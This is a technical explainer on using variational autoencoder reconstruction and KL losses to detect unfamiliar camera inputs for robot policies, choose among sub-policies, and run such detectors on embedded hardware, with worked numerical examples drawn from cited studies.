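# Variational autoencoder losses for detecting unfamiliar inputs and selecting among learned policies

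## Policies, unfamiliar inputs and variational autoencoders

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a neural network that compresses an input, such as a camera image, into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the input from that list. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced it as a way to learn the distribution behind a set of data. A VAE trained on images from one setting usually rebuilds new images from that setting well and images from elsewhere badly, so robotics researchers also use its reconstruction error as a rough measure of how unfamiliar an image is. Engineers can use that measure to stop a machine when it meets conditions outside its training, or to choose which of several learned controllers should drive it. The review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) lists many groups that monitor autonomous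 systems by reconstruction error, some with VAEs and others with simpler or more complex related models.

### Why a policy always answers

A policy is a learned function that maps what an agent observes to the action it takes. In *InFeR*, a paper on robots that steer by camera, Wang, Loo and Hsu (2025) write it as $\pi: \mathcal{O} \to \mathcal{A}$, where $\mathcal{O}$ is the set of possible images and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of possible actions, typically target velocities.

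A wheeled delivery robot with one forward camera might drive down a corridor, across a car park and over a lawn, using a separate sub-policy for each. Each of the three sub-policies turns a camera frame into a speed and a turning rate. The robot's builders could train them by imitation learning, where the network copies an expert's recorded driving, or by offline reinforcement learning, where it learns from stored experience which actions earn the most reward. Chen, Ganguly and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Generative Models for Offline Policy Learning*, treat these as the two main branches of learning from a fixed dataset. Under both methods, the data come from only some places. An input is familiar (in-distribution) if it comes from the distribution that produced the training data, and unfamiliar (out-of-distribution, or OOD) if it comes from a different one.

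If the robot rolls onto the lawn while the corridor sub-policy is controlling it, the sub-policy still outputs a turning rate. A neural network is a fixed chain of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear functions, so it accepts any array of pixel values of the right size. No step checks where the image came from, and ordinary training doesn't add such a check, because the training loss only measures errors on the training examples.

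Researchers disagree about how deep networks' predictions behave on unfamiliar inputs. Richter and Roy (2017), in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, describe them as erratic or unsafe. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that predictions moved towards a constant as inputs became less like the training data, across eight image and text datasets and three loss functions. The constant was usually close to the single answer that would minimise the training loss if the network had to ignore its input. They attribute this to unfamiliar inputs producing weaker signals in the later layers, so that the network's fixed bias terms dominate the output.

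For a policy trained on squared error, that single best answer is the average action in the training data. If the corridor recordings are mostly straight driving, with left and right corrections that roughly cancel, the average is to drive straight on, which is harmless on an open lawn but bad in front of a pond. Kang and colleagues did not test robot policies, and they found exceptions, such as adversarial inputs, so applying their findings here is an extrapolation. On either account, the policy outputs an ordinary-looking steering command.

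Reinforcement learning can make errors on unfamiliar inputs worse, because a policy that picks the action with the highest estimated reward will tend to pick actions whose reward is overestimated. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2019) showed that a network's reward estimates can be arbitrarily wrong where data are missing. In tests on a simulated hopping robot, the learner did worse than the agent that had gathered the data, even when both trained on the same data.

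A policy's errors also affect its later inputs. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) point out in *OOD-RL-Bench* that a policy's actions help to determine its next inputs, whereas an image classifier usually receives its inputs from outside. For example, a slightly wrong turn at the end of the corridor gives the camera a view even further from anything in the training data.

### Three kinds of change

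How well a detector works depends on what has changed from the training data. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) divides one step of interaction into five parts: the starting state, the observation mechanism (what the sensors report in a given state), the way the machine carries out its policy, the transition dynamics (which state follows a given state and action) and the reward. Under its definition, a distribution shift requires a change in at least one of these parts.

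*New-looking observations* come from a change in the observation mechanism. For example, someone replaces the corridor's white lamps with orange ones, or dew settles on the lens. The change alters the pixels but not the robot's position or the right action.

*Rarely visited states* can occur without any change in the environment. For example, a passer-by might nudge the robot until it faces the corridor wall at sixty degrees. The building is the same and the camera works, but the people who recorded the training data never drove at that angle. Wibowo and colleagues class such poor coverage as a problem with the dataset, not a shift in the environment. The distinction hardly matters for a detector, since the frame is unfamiliar either way.

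*Changed dynamics* can occur while observations still look normal. For example, when the ground under the lawn is waterlogged, the grass can look the same as always, but the wheels slip. Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, separate this case from rarely visited states because methods that measure a policy's uncertainty can miss it. The policy's uncertainty may be low in a state that was common in training, even though the same action now has a different result.

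A VAE that takes single camera frames can respond to orange lamps and odd angles, but it can't detect slipping wheels until the slip carries the robot somewhere that looks strange. One remedy, though not a guaranteed one, is to model transitions as well as frames, for example with a conditional VAE that reconstructs the next state given the current one. Mittag and colleagues tested eight detectors, some of which modelled transitions, on a simulated lunar lander. Several detected disturbed observations with high accuracy, but changes to how actions affect the craft remained difficult to detect. Real conditions also mix the two kinds of change, as when snow on the car park alters both its look and its grip. Wibowo and colleagues regard working out the source of a shift from the data alone as an open problem.

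### The plain autoencoder

Many detectors in robotics use the VAE's simpler ancestor. A plain autoencoder has an encoder $f$, which maps an input $x$ to a short code, and a decoder $g$, which maps the code back to an input $\hat{x} = g(f(x))$. Training adjusts both to make the squared distance

$$\|x - g(f(x))\|^2$$

small on the training data. Mittag and colleagues use the same quantity as their autoencoder's anomaly score. Dividing it by the number of pixels gives the mean squared error, the usual form of the reconstruction error.

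The code has to be much smaller than the input, or the network could simply copy the input. Pomerleau's *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation* gives the standard explanation of why a small code helps, using a driving network from the early 1990s with 960 input pixels and far fewer hidden units. Because there are so few hidden units, they come to encode the features that recur in the training images, such as the position and orientation of road edges. A road with a different number of lanes has features the code cannot represent, so the network reconstructs the image incorrectly. By the same reasoning, an autoencoder trained in the robot's corridor might encode the angle of the walls and the spacing of the doors. Given a picture of grass, it can only produce an image that resembles a corridor.

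Variational autoencoders tend to reconstruct unfamiliar images poorly, but the training loss never penalises good reconstructions of them. Mittag and colleagues warn that expressive autoencoders sometimes reconstruct unfamiliar images well.

### Building a VAE

A VAE replaces the single code with a distribution over codes. For one corridor frame $x$ the computation runs as follows.

1. The encoder outputs two numbers for each latent variable $j$ (each entry of the code): a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$. Together they define a Gaussian distribution $q(z \mid x)$, the latent distribution for that frame.
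2. The program draws random noise $\epsilon_j$ from a standard normal distribution and sets $z_j = \mu_j + \sigma_j \epsilon_j$. Writing the sample this way keeps it a smooth function of $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$, so training can adjust the encoder through the random step.
3. The decoder turns $z$ into a distribution over inputs, $p(x \mid z)$. For images this is often a predicted image $\hat{x}$ plus an assumed amount of Gaussian noise per pixel.
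4. A fixed prior $p(z)$, normally a standard Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every direction, gives the distribution that codes should follow before any frame arrives. Training pulls the latent distributions towards it.

Because of the noise, the decoder must reconstruct each image from a small range of codes around the mean. Training therefore favours a useful arrangement in which neighbouring codes decode to similar images. Training a plain autoencoder does not encourage this. When a program needs one fixed description of a frame, it usually uses the means $\mu$ without noise, which are called the latent embedding.

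Training maximises the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

$$\log p(x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\big[\log p(x \mid z)\big] \;-\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The left side is the log-probability that the model assigns to the input. Computing it directly is infeasible for any sizeable model because it requires summing over all possible codes, so Kingma and Welling maximise the right side, which is never greater than the left.

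The first term on the right is the expected reconstruction log-likelihood. With Gaussian pixel noise of variance $s^2$, it equals $-\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 / 2s^2$ plus a constant, averaged over the sampled codes, so raising it lowers the squared error. The second is the KL term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the frame's latent distribution from the prior. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The VAE's loss is the negative ELBO, which equals the negative of the first term plus the KL term.

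Kingma and Welling give the KL term for Gaussians in closed form. For one latent variable it is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\right).$$

Suppose the encoder gives mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 for some frame. Then $\sigma^2 = 0.25$ and $\ln 0.25 \approx -1.386$, so the KL term is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 0.25 - 1 + 1.386) \approx 0.818$ nats. (A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) The shifted mean contributes 0.5 of that and the narrower spread contributes the other 0.318. If the mean were 3 instead, the total would be about 4.82. With several latent variables, the contributions add up.

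### What beta does

Many implementations multiply the KL term by a weight $\beta$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\big[\log p(x \mid z)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

At $\beta = 1$, this loss is the ordinary VAE loss. A larger $\beta$ increases the penalty for giving each frame a distinctive latent distribution. *Disentangling by Factorising* (2018) explains that the code then carries less information about the input and reconstructions get worse.

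Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, trained a simplified model to draw small white shapes and slowly raised the amount of information that could pass through the bottleneck. The features that reduced pixel error the most appeared first. At 3.1 nats the reconstructions had the right position and little else. Size was right by 7.3 nats, the kind of shape by 15.4 and its rotation by 23.8.

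A VAE with a tight bottleneck blurs familiar frames too, which raises their error and leaves a detector with a smaller gap between familiar and unfamiliar frames. It first keeps whatever covers many pixels. In the robot's corridor, it would keep the walls and floor before a thin cable across the floor, even if the cable is what stops the robot.

The value of $\beta$ is hard to interpret without knowing whether the program sums the squared error over pixels or averages it, and papers sometimes leave this out. A colour frame of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 values. Averaging divides the reconstruction error by that number, so $\beta = 1$ with an averaged error acts like $\beta = 12{,}288$ with a summed one.

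### Alarm, router and embedding

The simplest use of the loss is as an alarm that flags any frame whose loss exceeds a threshold. The robot then switches to a cautious controller, stops or asks for human help. Richter and Roy built such a robot with a plain autoencoder. In familiar types of environment it drove 50% faster than a safe baseline, and in novel ones it reverted to the safe behaviour.

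With one VAE per sub-policy, a router can also use the losses to select which sub-policy acts. Each VAE scores the current frame, and the sub-policy whose VAE has the lowest loss drives. In an invented example, the corridor, car-park and lawn VAEs give errors of 0.012, 0.031 and 0.044, so the corridor sub-policy takes over. At the top of a staircase, the errors might be 0.090, 0.080 and 0.110. The car-park VAE now has the lowest error, but all three errors are high, so a router with a threshold would call the fallback. Pomerleau described both uses with autoencoding driving networks for one-lane and two-lane roads. The network with the better reconstruction steered, and poor reconstructions from both could show that neither was fit to steer.

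The alternative to routing is to train a single policy for the corridor, car park and lawn, and to feed it the latent embedding instead of the raw image. Burgess and colleagues cite earlier work in which embeddings from a VAE with a raised $\beta$ helped policies transfer to new conditions, including from simulation to real robots. This approach removes the need for thresholds and loss comparisons, but it also removes the warning. The encoder assigns an embedding to any image, so the policy gets no more warning of an unfamiliar frame than it would from raw pixels. Designers can restore the warning by keeping the decoder running. Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2018) did roughly that in *Variational Autoencoder for End-to-End Control of Autonomous Driving with Novelty Detection*. They trained one of their VAE's 25 latent variables to be the steering command and used the error in the rebuilt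 image to flag novel frames.

### Measuring a detector

Tests of detectors often use two measures. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one. The false-alarm rate is the share of familiar inputs that the detector flags as unfamiliar.

Suppose four familiar corridor frames have reconstruction errors of 0.010, 0.012, 0.015 and 0.030 (the last has a glare spot), and three frames from the lawn have errors of 0.020, 0.040 and 0.050. The lawn frame has the higher error in eleven of the twelve possible lawn-corridor pairs, the exception being 0.020 against 0.030, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. Random guessing would give 0.5. Values can fall below 0.5 because some VAEs rate certain unfamiliar images as more familiar than their own training data.

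AUROC involves no threshold, but a robot needs one. At a threshold of 0.018, the detector flags all three lawn frames and also the corridor frame with the glare, for a false-alarm rate of 25%. At 0.035, it raises no false alarms but misses one lawn frame. A detection rate is therefore incomplete without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold. Amini and colleagues report catching over 97% of frames from a different time of day, but how useful that is to a driver depends on how many ordinary frames the same threshold flags. Even a low false-alarm rate can produce many alarms when a camera takes ten frames a second. At a rate of 1%, the detector would flag 360 of the 36,000 frames taken in an hour on a route the robot was trained for.

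## Choosing what the autoencoder models and how inputs are scored

How well a detector separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs depends on what the VAE learns to reconstruct and how the result is scored. The delivery robot's VAE could reconstruct camera frames, features another network extracts from them, or the robot's next state.

### Raw frames

The simplest option is to train the VAE on frames. It can then detect observations that look new and states that are rarely visited, but not changes in dynamics that don't affect how the frames look.

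The score can miss small objects because it averages the error over the whole picture. Suppose a cable covers 40 of the 4,096 pixels in a 64-by-64 frame, and the VAE reconstructs bare floor in its place, missing each colour value by 0.3. The squared error on those pixels is 0.09, which adds 0.09 × 40/4,096, or about 0.0009, to the mean squared error of the frame. A corridor frame that would otherwise score 0.012 now scores about 0.013, well under the threshold of 0.018 in the earlier example, while the harmless glare spot scored 0.030, well over it.

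Backgrounds cause a related problem. In *Comparison of Anomaly Detectors*, Škvára, Franců and colleagues (2020) give the example of a detector trained on photographs of birds, mostly taken against the sky. Because the sky fills most of each picture, a bird on grass is statistically unusual, while an aeroplane in the sky is not.

### Features from a pretrained network

A VAE can reconstruct features from a network pretrained on a large and varied set of images, instead of reconstructing pixels. These features tend to describe objects and textures, so a cable in the image may change them more than it changes the average pixel.

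Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, trained a VAE on features from DINOv2, a general-purpose image network whose weights they kept fixed. In their simulations, a robot arm pushes small particles, pushes a rope or moves a cloth. It plans with a world model, a network that predicts the features of the next image from those of the current image and an action. The planner samples many action sequences, predicts the outcome of each one and assigns it the cost

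$$L = L_g + w \sum_i L_{r,i}.$$

Here $L_g$ is the distance between the final predicted features and those of a goal image, $L_{r,i}$ is the VAE's mean squared error on the $i$-th predicted state, and $w$ is a weight. The planner then samples new sequences near those with the lowest combined loss and repeats. The VAE term steers the planner away from predicted states unlike the training data, where the world model is least reliable.

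Jing and Boularias measured the mismatch between the final and the desired arrangement, averaged over five scenes per task. Adding the VAE term reduced it from 0.391 to 0.362 for the particles, from 1.394 to 1.014 for the rope and from 9.228 to 5.372 for the cloth. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit because they use the best of several values of the weight $w$ for each task. With $w$ fixed at 0.25, the rope result is 1.146, better than without the VAE. At 0.125, the particle result is 0.422, worse than without it. Replacing DINOv2 with ResNet, an older image network, gave worse results on all three tasks, but it also changed the features behind the world model's predictions, so the comparison doesn't show which features suit a detector.

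A VAE trained on features can detect the same two kinds of change as one trained on raw frames, but with different sensitivity. A network trained to recognise objects in any light may produce nearly the same features under white and orange lamps, and the VAE would then fail to detect the new lamps. That does little harm if the policy takes the same features as its input, but a policy that takes raw pixels may fail under the new lamps without being flagged by the detector.

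Motion is another possible input. *Compressing VAE-Based Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Embedded Deployment* (Bansal, Yuhas and Easwaran, 2024) describes a detector that reconstructs optical flow, the apparent movement of each part of the picture from one frame to the next. One VAE takes the horizontal movement over six successive flow fields, and another takes the vertical. Slipping wheels alter the flow, but a slip can look the same as a gentle command, and this detector doesn't receive the command.

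### The next state

A conditional VAE can include the command. Its encoder and decoder both receive some extra information, the condition, along with their usual inputs. To model transitions, the condition is the current observation $x_t$ and the action $a_t$, and the VAE reconstructs the next observation $x_{t+1}$. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x_{t+1}, x_t, a_t)}\big[\log p(x_{t+1} \mid z, x_t, a_t)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x_{t+1}, x_t, a_t)\,\|\,p(z)\big),$$

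which is a lower bound on $\log p(x_{t+1} \mid x_t, a_t)$. *Deep Verifier Networks* (2019) applies the same construction to image classification, with a class label as the condition. The COTD detector, which comes up again with alarm thresholds, also scores transitions.

Suppose a command of 0.5 metres per second normally moves the robot 0.050 metres in a tenth of a second, with a standard deviation of 0.005 metres. On waterlogged grass, the same command moves it 0.030 metres, which is four standard deviations less than normal. The squared error divided by twice the variance is 0.0004/0.00005, or 8 nats.

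This design can fail because the encoder receives the actual next observation. It can pass the surprising part through $z$, which lets the decoder reconstruct it well, so the surprise raises the KL term and not the reconstruction error. Scoring with both terms avoids this, as does drawing $z$ from the prior and comparing the resulting prediction with the actual observation.

The other risk is that the decoder copies the current frame, including the orange lamps. Copying can give a low error because consecutive frames are nearly identical at ten frames a second. A conditional VAE can reveal changed dynamics, but it may be poor at detecting observations that look new, so it is safer to also run a VAE on single frames.

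### World-model error in DreamerV3

Some reinforcement-learning systems already contain a model of transitions. DreamerV3 is an algorithm that trains a policy largely on experience generated by a learned world model. This model is close to a VAE with a memory: an encoder compresses each observation into a random code, a recurrent network predicts later codes, and a decoder turns them back into observations. Engineers usually discard it after training. Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, kept it running. At every step the model predicted the next 16 observations, and once those steps had passed, the program computed

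$$e_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16} |\hat{x}_{t+i} - x_{t+i}|.$$

It computed the same average for predicted rewards. The full error for any moment is available only 16 steps later, which would be 1.6 seconds for a robot that takes ten steps a second. The predictions also use actions that the policy chooses in the predicted states, so randomness in the policy adds to the error.

In one simulation, a two-legged figure walked normally for 500 steps, with a smoothed error of 2 or less. Domberg and Schildbach then raised gravity by 50%. The figure fell repeatedly, and the error rose with each fall. In another simulation, a robot arm picked up a ball and held it at a target. At step 480 they tripled the gear ratio of the elbow, and the smoothed error rose from about 0.4 to about 1.0. The largest deviation was in the rotational velocity of the elbow, the faulty joint. On a real 600-gram quadcopter,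 a blow from a broomstick produced a clear peak in the error, though the ordinary error fluctuated more than in simulation. The method also worked on images from a simulated lunar lander, where a sudden push made the predicted and actual positions diverge.

In the robot-arm run, the smoothed error peaked at about 1.5 while the arm was picking up the ball, before any fault, so a fixed threshold low enough to catch the broken elbow at 1.0 would have raised a false alarm. Domberg and Schildbach couldn't distinguish some other changes from noise in the average error, but individual variables often deviated visibly, so they suggest monitoring variables separately or in groups. They report individual runs without AUROCs or false-alarm rates, which is enough to show that the signal exists but not how reliable it is.

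A world model's latent variables can also supply a score. In *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025) look for sudden changes in appearance or transitions. In a poster on the same work, *Do World Models Already Have Built-In Anomaly Detection?*, they compare a bound on a KL divergence in latent space with a detector based on observations and another based on an ensemble of networks. They report that world models detected novel transitions more effectively than earlier methods did.

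### Six scores

A trained VAE can score a frame in several ways. In the table, $D$ is the number of values in the input, $z_l$ and $z_k$ are samples from the latent distribution of the frame, and $\mu(x_i)$ is the latent embedding of training frame $i$. A higher score means a less familiar frame.

| Score | Formula | Work per frame |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean squared error | $\frac{1}{D}\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$ | Encoder once, decoder once |
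| Reconstruction probability, as a negative log | $-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \log p(x \mid z_l)$ | Encoder once, decoder $L$ times |
| Negative ELBO | The line above plus the KL term | The same, plus a short sum |
| Importance-weighted likelihood, as a negative log | $-\log \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{p(x \mid z_k)\,p(z_k)}{q(z_k \mid x)}$ | Encoder once, decoder $K$ times |
| KL term alone | $\frac{1}{2}\sum_j (\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma_j^2)$ | Encoder once |
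| Distance in latent space | $\min_i \lVert \mu(x) - \mu(x_i) \rVert$ | Encoder once, plus a search through stored embeddings |

Mean squared error is the usual reconstruction score. Programs normally decode the mean $\mu$ instead of random samples, which takes less computation and gives the same frame the same score each time. *ARES* (2022) explains that the standard score assumes every reconstruction error is drawn from one fixed Gaussian, although errors on normal inputs are larger in some regions of latent space than in others. A corridor wall covered in notices will have a higher error than a bare one, so a single threshold will be too strict for the first wall or too loose for the second. *ARES* therefore compares each error with those of training inputs that have similar latent codes, and adds a score for how rare the code is.

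### Reconstruction probability

An and Cho (2015) proposed a different remedy in *Variational Autoencoder based Anomaly Detection using Reconstruction Probability*. Their decoder outputs a standard deviation as well as a mean for each value, so large errors can count less toward the score where the training data vary a lot.

A decoder might predict a standard deviation of 0.2 for a pixel on a flickering lamp and 0.02 for one on a plain wall. If its reconstruction of each pixel is off by 0.1, the squared error is 0.01 for both. The Gaussian negative log-likelihood divides this by twice the variance, which gives 0.125 nats for the lamp and 12.5 nats for the wall. It also includes the logarithm of the standard deviation, which narrows the gap by 2.3 nats, so the wall pixel adds about 10 nats more to the loss than the lamp pixel.

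The gain disappears if the decoder's standard deviation is a constant. The score is then the squared error, averaged over samples and rescaled, so it ranks frames almost exactly as mean squared error does. It is worth checking whether a library fixes the standard deviation. The documentation for Seldon's VAE detector, *alibi_detect.od.vae*, lists both scores, with mean squared error as the default and ten samples per input. The detector's default training loss fixes the standard deviation at 0.05 for every feature.

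An and Cho tested their score on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained a VAE on nine of the ten digits and treated the tenth as the anomaly, then repeated this for each digit. The score's AUROC was higher than that of a plain autoencoder for nine of the ten digits, and averaged 0.73 against 0.69. The two networks also differed in structure and training, so the improvement may not be due entirely to the score. When 1 was the missing digit, the AUROC was 0.136, far below chance. An and Cho attribute this to the 1 being a single vertical stroke, which the VAE had already learned from digits such as 4, 7 and 9.

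They also argue that a probability threshold means the same thing for any data, but this isn't quite right for pixels. A continuous decoder gives a probability density, which depends on the units and can exceed 1, so a threshold chosen for one camera may not suit another.

### Adding the KL term

The negative ELBO adds the KL term to the reconstruction score. *Variational autoencoders for anomaly detection in choice modelling datasets* (2026) still uses this sum, with An and Cho's reconstruction probability as the reconstruction score. Adding the KL term takes almost no extra computation because the VAE already computes the quantities it needs, but the result then depends on the decoder's assumed noise.

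Suppose input A has a summed squared error of 0.04 and a KL term of 0.818, while input B has an error of 0.09 and a KL term of 0.05. If the decoder has a fixed standard deviation $s$, each input's score is its error divided by $2s^2$, plus its KL term, leaving out a constant that is the same for both.

| Decoder standard deviation | Score of A | Score of B | Less familiar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
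| 0.1 | 0.04/0.02 + 0.818 = 2.82 | 0.09/0.02 + 0.05 = 4.55 | B |
| 0.2 | 0.04/0.08 + 0.818 = 1.32 | 0.09/0.08 + 0.05 = 1.18 | A |

Doubling the standard deviation reverses the ranking, even though the errors and KL terms stay the same. The two inputs tie at a standard deviation of about 0.18. The choice of standard deviation determines how much the KL term counts relative to the errors, even when someone makes that choice by habit.

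The imbalance between the reconstruction and KL terms is usually much greater with real frames. A mean squared error of 0.012 over 12,288 values sums to about 147, which gives about 7,370 nats at a standard deviation of 0.1. Thirty latent variables with 0.818 nats each add only about 25. The negative ELBO of a camera frame is then almost the same as its rescaled reconstruction error. *Anomaly Detection for Skin Disease Images Using Variational Autoencoder* (2018) scores images with the sum and with each term separately to find out how much each term helps, which is a sensible check for any detector.

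### Importance-weighted likelihood

The ELBO can be far below $\log p(x)$. *Importance Weighted Autoencoders* (2015) introduced a tighter bound, the logarithm of the average weight of $K$ sampled codes, where each code $z_k$ has weight $w_k = p(x \mid z_k)\,p(z_k)/q(z_k \mid x)$. Suppose three codes have log-weights of −100, −101 and −105. Averaging the logarithms, as the ELBO does, gives −102. Averaging the weights before taking the logarithm gives about −100.8, because the largest weight dominates the average. On average, using more samples never loosens the bound, and it converges to the true log-likelihood as $K$ grows.

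Each sample needs its own decoder pass. *Deep Verifier Networks* uses 100 samples, and *adVAE* (2019), which averages reconstructions rather than weights, uses 1,000. If a pass takes 5 milliseconds and the computer runs them one after another, 100 passes take half a second, but the robot's camera delivers a frame every tenth of a second.

The extra work may not improve detection. *The Exponentially Tilted Gaussian Prior for Variational Autoencoders* (2021) rejected the tighter bound because it was slower and didn't improve detection with that paper's model. The bound can also remain loose. *On the Quantitative Analysis of Decoder-Based Generative Models* (2016) found that the bound was below the true log-likelihood of MNIST digits by at least 33.2 nats on training images and 187.4 nats on test images. If the gap is larger for new images of a familiar kind, a threshold set on the training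 images will produce too many false alarms. Even an exact likelihood can be higher for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones, which is why some detectors use likelihood ratios or other corrected scores.

### Scores from the encoder alone

The robot can compute the KL term and latent distances without running the decoder while it drives. Skipping the decoder roughly halves the computation for a VAE whose decoder mirrors its encoder.

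The KL term measures how far a frame's latent distribution lies from the prior, not how far the frame lies from the training data. Even familiar frames have a positive KL term if their codes are informative. An unfamiliar frame can also have a low KL term if it contains little that the encoder responds to, since the encoder may then output a distribution close to the prior. Input B would be such a case, since the VAE reconstructs it badly but its KL term is only 0.05.

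Comparing a frame's embedding with those of the training frames avoids this confusion. An hour of driving at ten frames a second gives 36,000 embeddings. With 30 latent variables each, that is about a million stored numbers, which is small compared with a network of several million weights. However, the encoder may map an unfamiliar frame to the same place as an ordinary one, and without the decoder the program can't detect that the reconstruction differs from the frame.

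Reconstruction error has the opposite gap. *Anomaly scores for generative models* (2019) shows an autoencoder that reconstructs well in areas where there were no training data at all, which a check on the code's probability could catch. Several scores therefore combine the two. *The Exponentially Tilted Gaussian Prior for Variational Autoencoders* adds the reconstruction distance to a penalty on codes whose distance from the origin differs from the one its prior favours:

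$$\|x - \hat{x}\| + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\|z\| - \|\mu^\star\|\big)^2.$$

Škvára and colleagues describe a more exact combination that accounts for how the decoder stretches latent space around each code. It requires a singular value decomposition of the decoder's matrix of derivatives for every input, which takes a lot of computation.

### Reconstruction error against KL in InFeR

The InFeR experiments offer an unusually clean comparison of two scores because Wang and colleagues computed both from the same VAE weights. They trained their models on 30 hours of recordings of people steering a robot along indoor and outdoor paths. For the test, they recorded 180 ten-second trajectories with a four-legged Spot robot. Half were normal, and the other 90 contained a failure at the eight-second mark. The failures were divided equally among blacked-out cameras, blocked paths and moving obstacles close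 by.

Mean squared error performed poorly for both the VAE and a plain autoencoder. The KL score from the same VAE did significantly better. Wang and colleagues attribute this to compression, since a short code leaves out much of the noise in a reconstructed image. In their examples, reconstruction error was high wherever a picture contained fine detail, which caused false alarms. It also often missed blocked paths with few visual features.

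The design of the test probably widened the gap. All 180 trajectories came from new places, half of them offices and gardens unlike those in the training data, and a drive through a new garden counted as normal if nothing went wrong. A score that rises for any new scenery does badly on this test, even if it measures unfamiliarity correctly. The result therefore favours the KL term for predicting navigation failures, but doesn't show that it measures unfamiliarity better.

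Wang and colleagues then moved the KL score into the policy. They inserted a latent distribution between the policy's image encoder and the part that outputs actions, and retrained the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid o)}\big[\log p(a \mid z)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid o)\,\|\,p(z)\big),$$

where $o$ is the image and $a$ is the expert's action. This is the VAE objective with one change: the decoder reconstructs the action and not the image. Details that don't affect steering therefore have no reason to enter the code. The detector also needs no network of its own, because the policy computes the KL term every time it acts. The version built on DECISION, a policy with a memory of earlier frames, had the highest AUROC by a clear margin.

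Wang and colleagues note that models trained without actions detected failures about as well as those trained with them. The actions helped more with finding the cause. To locate it, the program draws a heatmap of how strongly each image region raises the KL score. In one scene with a closed door, the retrained policy's heatmap marked the door, while the ordinary VAE's marked the texture of the floor.

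A recovery routine uses this heatmap to turn the robot away from the marked side or, if that doesn't apply, retraces the robot's recent movements. After a set number of failed attempts, it requests help. Wang and colleagues compared this routine with a "blind" version that responds to the same alarms with random corrective actions. In ten trials per failure type, both versions detected every dead end. The heatmap version handled all ten, averaging 8.5 seconds, and the blind version handled seven, averaging 17.4 seconds.

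Wang and colleagues consider localisation especially important for obstacles that suddenly appear close to the robot. For these obstacles, the informed version handled eight of the nine it detected, and the blind version handled five of nine. Fisher's exact test gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.29, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Size and speed

A score must arrive early enough for the robot to act on it. In *Embedded Out-of-Distribution Detection on an Autonomous Robot Platform*, Yuhas, Feng and colleagues (2021) ran a KL-based detector on a Duckiebot, a small wheeled robot with a Raspberry Pi computer. In each of 40 runs, the robot drove towards an obstacle 70 centimetres away, and an alarm stopped the motors. The robot stopped in time in 35 runs and crashed in the other five.

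In all 40 trials, the camera captured a frame that scored above the threshold before the robot reached the obstacle, but in five the detector finished too late to prevent a crash. Its median run took 0.542 seconds, during which the camera delivered about 16 new frames. The last two runs before each crash took between 0.62 and 1.33 seconds. Yuhas and colleagues attribute the delays to an operating system that doesn't guarantee when a task will finish. The threshold was also sensitive. It was set at the 80th percentile of familiar scores, so about one familiar frame in five would have stopped the robot.

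An accelerator chip doesn't always make a detector faster. *Improving Variational Autoencoder based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Embedded Real-time Applications* (2021), which introduced the optical-flow detector, used a model with 2.2 million parameters. Its encoder was converted from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit integers and ran on a separate accelerator chip. The run time rose by 42%, because sending intermediate results back over a USB 2.0 cable took more time than the chip saved.

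Bansal and colleagues made the detector itself smaller, on a Duckiebot with a Jetson Nano computer. Their starting point was a VAE with about 17 million parameters and a size of 67 megabytes. It used only the KL term as its score, so they discarded the decoder after training. Low and medium brightness counted as familiar and high brightness as unfamiliar. The uncompressed detector had an AUROC of 0.852 and caught 95.5% of unfamiliar frames, with a false-alarm rate of 25%. They tried three kinds of compression:

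- Quantisation stores the weights as 8-bit integers. It reduced the model to about 18 megabytes, and a run took between 56 and 90 milliseconds depending on the variant. One variant, which simulates the rounding during training, slightly exceeded the original AUROC.
- Pruning sets the least important weights to zero. The VAE's loss held up until about 60% of the network was gone, but the AUROC had already dropped sharply after about 50%.
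- Distillation trains a smaller "student" network to imitate the original. Removing one fully connected layer left about 7 million parameters. Removing a convolutional layer as well left only 400,000, but detection got worse.

The combined procedure prunes half the weights, removes the layer with the most zeros, trains the smaller network and repeats until accuracy falls below a set limit. It then returns to the last network that met the limit and searches for the most pruning that still meets it. For the optical-flow detector, this reduced run time by 20% on the GPU and 28% on the CPU and kept AUROC within 5% of the original.

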